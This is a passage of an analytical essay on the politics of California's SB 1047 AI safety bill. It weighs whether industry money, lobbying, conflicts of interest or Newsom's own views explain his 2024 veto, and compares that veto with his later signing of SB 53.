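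Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He wrote that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. But Sacks's warning about queues does not apply to SB 1047, which would have let developers test their own models and release them without waiting for state approval.

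Anthropic's conduct in 2024 supports only half of Amodei's reply. The company wanted the bill to exempt small developers, but it also asked for weaker enforcement, which would have benefited the leading companies, including Anthropic.

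## The accusation that industry money produced the veto

Supporters of SB 1047, for their part, blamed industry money for the veto. They said that AI companies had stopped asking for regulation once a legislature offered it, that investors had spread false claims about the bill, and that Newsom had given the industry the victory it could not win in the legislature.

The accusation is partly right. Y Combinator's most alarming claim about the bill was false, and prominent opponents had long-standing ties to Newsom. But he had reasons for a veto that did not depend on donations, and a year later he signed a law on the same subject. There is no direct evidence that he would have signed SB 1047 if its opponents had spent less.

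### The supporters' case

The accusation of hypocrisy came before the veto. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, pointed out that OpenAI was speaking out against a bill about catastrophic risk even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that advanced AI could mean "lights out for all of us". Wiener had made a similar point in his July letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, writing that the large developers had already publicly committed to the safety tests his bill would require.

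This criticism fits some opponents better than others. Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned against AI regulation well before the bill existed, so its opposition was consistent with its earlier position. OpenAI said it wanted federal rules, and a company can sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state laws. Lovely argued that Republicans had promised to block meaningful federal legislation, and that a company holding out for it was therefore choosing no law in practice.

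After the veto, the criticism turned to Newsom. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blamed "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed the veto to a "tech industry pressure campaign".

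Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund was more measured, telling Politico that the dispute had begun as "an intra-tech fight" but that supporters ended up facing an industry that was not used to substantive regulation and wanted to stay that way (White and Korte, 2024, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*).

Before the veto, the bill's opponents had lost the votes in the legislature but won substantial concessions in the August amendments. Gary Marcus, an AI scientist and strong critic of the industry, told KQED's *California Blinks* that legislators had "watered down" the bill and that its value was mainly symbolic by the time it reached Newsom.

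The lobbying reports don't show heavy spending on SB 1047 in particular, so the accusation rests mostly on other kinds of money, such as past campaign donations, investments and the prospect of future donations.

### The claim that developers could go to jail

The argument about prison is the best test of the false-claims charge. In the summer of 2024, the bill required developers to send the state a certification signed under penalty of perjury. As Andreessen Horowitz quoted the clause, the certification had to describe the critical harms a model "may reasonably cause or enable". It also had to assess the risk that the developer's safety protocol would not prevent those harms.

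This clause was the basis for Y Combinator's warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Andreessen Horowitz was more careful, saying that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability".

Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. He wrote that a good-faith mistake, a wrong prediction about a model, or any harm the model later caused would not be perjury. He called Y Combinator's claim a "scare tactic" and said Andreessen Horowitz had left out that only people who intentionally lied to the state could face prosecution.

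Andreessen Horowitz conceded in August that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that the subject of the certification was too vague for this to be very reassuring. An executive would have to decide which risks to mention and how to describe them, and might face prosecution for omitting a terrible but unlikely one. The firm expected lawyers to respond by listing every conceivable danger, making the certifications less informative. It said it knew of no earlier law that made software developers swear to a product's risks before releasing it.

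An executive who tested whether a model could help make biological weapons, found no sign that it could and honestly certified that the risk was low would not have committed perjury, even if a terrorist later used the model to make a weapon. Hiding a failed test could have been perjury. The case would have been harder if an executive had left out a worrying internal memo because they thought it was wrong. A prosecutor would have struggled to prove a knowing lie, but the executive might still have feared an investigation.

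Y Combinator's claim was therefore false. Andreessen Horowitz's sentence was literally true but likely to mislead founders who didn't know what perjury requires. The firm's later argument about vague certifications was reasonable. Lovely grouped both firms' statements as untrue or misleading, which is a little unfair to Andreessen Horowitz because it was more careful.

Wiener's letter to the investors also contained a mistake. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. But KQED reports that he later removed text that would have let the Attorney General sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe. The July version of the bill therefore gave the state broader power to sue than he described.

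The jail claim rested weakly on the bill's penalty for perjury, which the August amendments removed six weeks before the veto. The claim may still have helped the opposition by alarming founders, some of whom grilled Wiener at a Y Combinator event in July. But Newsom did not mention prison or perjury when he explained his decision.

The argument about open-source AI is more likely to have influenced Newsom. Fortune (2024) reported that on September 17 he said he worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He could have got this idea from the false claim that the bill would require developers to shut down copies outside their control, or from the more reasonable worry that liability would discourage Meta from releasing models.

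### Fei-Fei Li's article and her company

The false claim about shutdowns also appeared in the most influential article against the bill. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that the bill would harm the country's AI ecosystem. She wrote that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development because programmers would not build on software that might disappear. She also objected that developers would be liable for misuse they could not predict, and that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

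Li did not mention the amendment on shutdowns that Wiener had described in his letter five weeks earlier. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold but feared that larger public investment in research would push them over it. For that to happen, a university would have had to spend more than $100 million on computing for a single model.

Neither the Fortune article nor its author note mentioned Li's startup, World Labs, or Andreessen Horowitz's investment in it. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, puts World Labs's funding at $230 million. Astral Codex Ten complained that the members of Congress who cited Li did not mention Andreessen Horowitz's investment either. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz was more open about his own position that December, saying that as a venture capitalist he "clearly" had a bias (Fortune,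 2024).

The dispute grew when Newsom announced on the day of the veto that Li would help lead a group advising him on AI safeguards. Olle told Politico it was "ironic" to give this job to outspoken critics of the bill, and doubted that anything meaningful would come of it. Li answered that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the people building AI. She said that if leading a startup was a conflict of interest, the same was true of the big technology companies that had long had the most say in policy.

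That is a fair defense of her place in the group, where everyone could know about her company, but it doesn't address the complaint about Fortune, whose readers were not told.

Olle's prediction was too pessimistic. Wiener based SB 53 on the recommendations of Li's group, and Olle's own organization sponsored the bill. The group did not stop efforts to regulate frontier AI, whatever Newsom intended when he chose Li.

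### Access to Newsom

Newsom has known technology executives for most of his career. The Los Angeles Times reports that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding and that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, is godfather to his oldest child. In August 2024, while the Assembly was considering SB 1047, Newsom signed an agreement with the chip company Nvidia to train students, teachers and workers in AI, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

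Newsom also owed the industry for its help in 2021, when he faced a recall election. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against the recall. They included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the investor Ron Conway. Astral Codex Ten says Conway gave $200,000 and rallied other technology leaders against the recall.

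Of the donors the Los Angeles Times names, White and Korte list only Conway among the bill's opponents. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that Conway lobbied hard against it and owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Those investments don't fully explain his position, since Anthropic cautiously supported the final bill. He had also backed Wiener, so his support did not guarantee that a politician would do what he wanted.

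According to Transformer, the lobbyist Andreessen Horowitz hired was Jason Kinney, a friend of Newsom's since the early 2000s who had helped write his speeches. Kinney's firm, Axiom Advisors, opened shortly after Newsom was elected governor and reported $10.9 million for lobbying work by September 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom's friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020). That December, after an outcry over his attending Kinney's birthday dinner during the pandemic, Newsom barred his paid political advisers from lobbying his administration, though the rule did not cover unpaid advice.

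Kinney's spokeswoman said he kept his advice to Newsom separate from his lobbying. Newsom's spokeswoman said the governor had never hesitated to turn down people he had known for years. The newspaper found that some of Axiom's clients got what they wanted and others did not. California's lobbying reports would not show whether Kinney spoke to Newsom about SB 1047, so his hiring is much stronger evidence of what Andreessen Horowitz hoped to gain than of what it got.

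Supporters had access too. More than a hundred Hollywood figures urged Newsom to sign the bill, including actor Mark Hamill, director J.J. Abrams and SAG-AFTRA president Fran Drescher. Wiener held a press conference with doctors, youth groups and the National Organization for Women. But the bill's richest supporter, Elon Musk, was little help with Newsom because the two had been feuding publicly.

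In mid-September, Newsom watched two AI leaders argue about the bill backstage at a conference. Days before the veto, he said his decision on such bills "depends on who the last person on the call was". That sounds like he was admitting that access decided the matter, though he may only have meant that both sides were persuasive. White and Korte called the veto one of his least surprising decisions of the year, so he may also have been exaggerating his indecision.

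Californians supported the bill 62 to 25, according to Astral Codex Ten, in a poll with neutral wording that people from both sides agreed on after a dispute over an earlier, slanted poll. Stigler's theory suggests why this support may not have helped. Few of those voters would have chosen a governor based on SB 1047, while a handful of investors cared about it a great deal and would remember what the governor did.

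### Newsom's stated reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill used size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

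Addressing the complaint about dangerous small models would have extended the bill to more companies, while addressing the complaint about harmless uses of large models would have reduced what it required of them. Newsom could consistently want both changes, because regulating AI according to how people use it would allow for both. But that approach works poorly for the disasters SB 1047 addressed, because a terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon will ignore rules about its use, even though a hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients can follow them.

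Scott Alexander doubted in Astral Codex Ten that anyone sincerely believed the bill did too little about small models. He overlooked the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition, which had told legislators that a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. But the coalition used this argument to attack the bill's threshold and did not ask the state to regulate small models too. Newsom could have taken the argument from the bill's opponents, whether or not it was his real reason for the veto.

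Parts of the veto message also resemble what Democrats in Congress had told Newsom. Eight members of Congress wrote in August that methods for handling AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill neglected "demonstrable AI risks", as Roll Call (2024) reported. Newsom wrote of a technology "still in its infancy" and of "demonstrable risks to public safety". These phrases are common, and the similarity could mean that the members persuaded him or just that he agreed with them.

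Even if the industry supplied Newsom's reasons for the veto, he rejected some of its other arguments. OpenAI had argued that the federal government should handle these risks, but Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols.

Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature. By contrast, Newsom had proposed amendments to a bill requiring human operators in large self-driving trucks before vetoing it the same weekend as SB 1047. His silence on SB 1047 suggests that he was not looking for a version he could sign, but it doesn't explain why.

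### Other explanations for the veto

The simplest alternative explanation is that Newsom was protecting the state's economy. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said at the September conference, according to Bloomberg (2024). He began the argument in his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

The state's budget gave Newsom another reason. California relies heavily on income taxes from wealthy residents, and the technology industry's booms and busts had recently turned a large surplus into a deficit. Geek News Central (2024) quoted a letter against the bill which warned that losing even a few AI startups could hurt the state's finances. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organized local opposition, especially from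 the industry that causes the largest swings in tax revenue.

Industry money also reaches the state as tax revenue, which pays for schools and health care, and a governor may worry about losing it without any lobbying. The opponents could still have influenced him by exaggerating the danger. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that few people in Sacramento could judge the bill's technical effects for themselves. After hearing so many warnings from the industry, they may have decided that a veto was safer.

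Newsom also faced pressure from his own party. In an August 7 letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to address this one. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) disputed several of her claims. Lofgren also wrote to Newsom and personally urged legislators to reject the bill.

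Nancy Pelosi, who is close to Newsom, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and she praised him within an hour of the veto. Many people saw her intervention as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who was interested in her seat in Congress and might have had to run against her daughter Christine. If so, the Pelosi family's political plans may have contributed to the veto as much as anything Andreessen Horowitz did.

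Industry money may have influenced Newsom's decision indirectly, through these politicians. Lovely reports that Lofgren had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capitalists, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. But her district covers much of Silicon Valley, so she would have reason to listen to technology companies even if they gave her nothing.

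Newsom's national ambitions are harder to separate from donations. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, said that anyone planning a presidential campaign would be afraid to anger so many technology donors. By this explanation, Newsom was influenced by donations he hoped to receive later, which would not appear in any lobbying report. But ambition could also have been a reason to sign, since the bill was popular and voters might blame him for a later disaster if he vetoed it. Kousser thought Newsom was considering how people would judge the decision in five or ten years.

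Or Newsom may simply have agreed with the critics. He wrote a 2013 book about bringing technology into government, and he has often warned against over-regulating the industry. A politician with those views might have vetoed SB 1047 even if its opponents had never given him money, and they might have given it because he already held those views.

### Newsom's record on technology bills

Newsom's decisions on other bills are a rough test of whether industry money produced the veto. The table lists bills that reporters have used to describe his relationship with the industry, so they are not a random sample.

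| Year | Bill | Positions taken | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Children's privacy online | NetChoice, a trade association, sued to block it | Signed |
| 2023 | Human operators in large self-driving trucks | Teamsters in favor | Vetoed |
| 2024 | Second version of the truck bill | Teamsters in favor | Vetoed |
| 2024 | Limits on "addictive feeds" for minors | Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed | Signed |
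| 2024 | SB 1047 | Most large AI developers opposed; Anthropic cautiously in favor | Vetoed |
| 2025 | SB 53 | Anthropic in favor; OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz raised objections | Signed |
| 2025 | Child safety and AI | TechNet campaigned for a veto | Vetoed |

Newsom signed the limits on social media feeds, although Meta had at least as much at stake in them as in SB 1047 and belongs to Chamber of Progress, along with Google, Amazon and Apple. That suggests donations and lobbying did not simply buy his decisions. He seems more willing to restrict established social media companies than newer industries such as AI and self-driving vehicles, which he protects. His motive could be conviction, concern for the state's economy or a wish to keep investors on his side.

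SB 53 is the closest comparison to SB 1047 because it had the same author and much the same subject. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reports that OpenAI wrote to Newsom that AI developers should have to comply only with federal standards, and that Andreessen Horowitz suggested some California bills might be unconstitutional. A 2026 opinion column on ArcaMax says that the industry tried and failed to stop SB 53. Newsom signed it, so industry opposition was not enough by itself to produce a veto.

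But SB 53 was a milder bill that focused on disclosure and lacked the liability for harm that developers had fought in 2024. People who believe the money explanation can say that the industry had already won the part it cared about most, while those who take Newsom at his word can say that he sought expert advice and signed a law based on it, as he had promised. Both accounts also fit his veto that autumn of a child safety bill, which TechNet had attacked in social media advertisements reported by Magzter.

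SB 53 does cast doubt on the reason Newsom stressed most, because it kept SB 1047's compute threshold. Small, specialized models can still be dangerous, and SB 53 doesn't cover them either. Newsom may have thought size was an acceptable basis for requiring disclosure but not for imposing liability, or the experts may have changed his mind. If neither is true, he probably objected mainly to what SB 1047 would have required of large developers, and the size threshold was easier to criticize.
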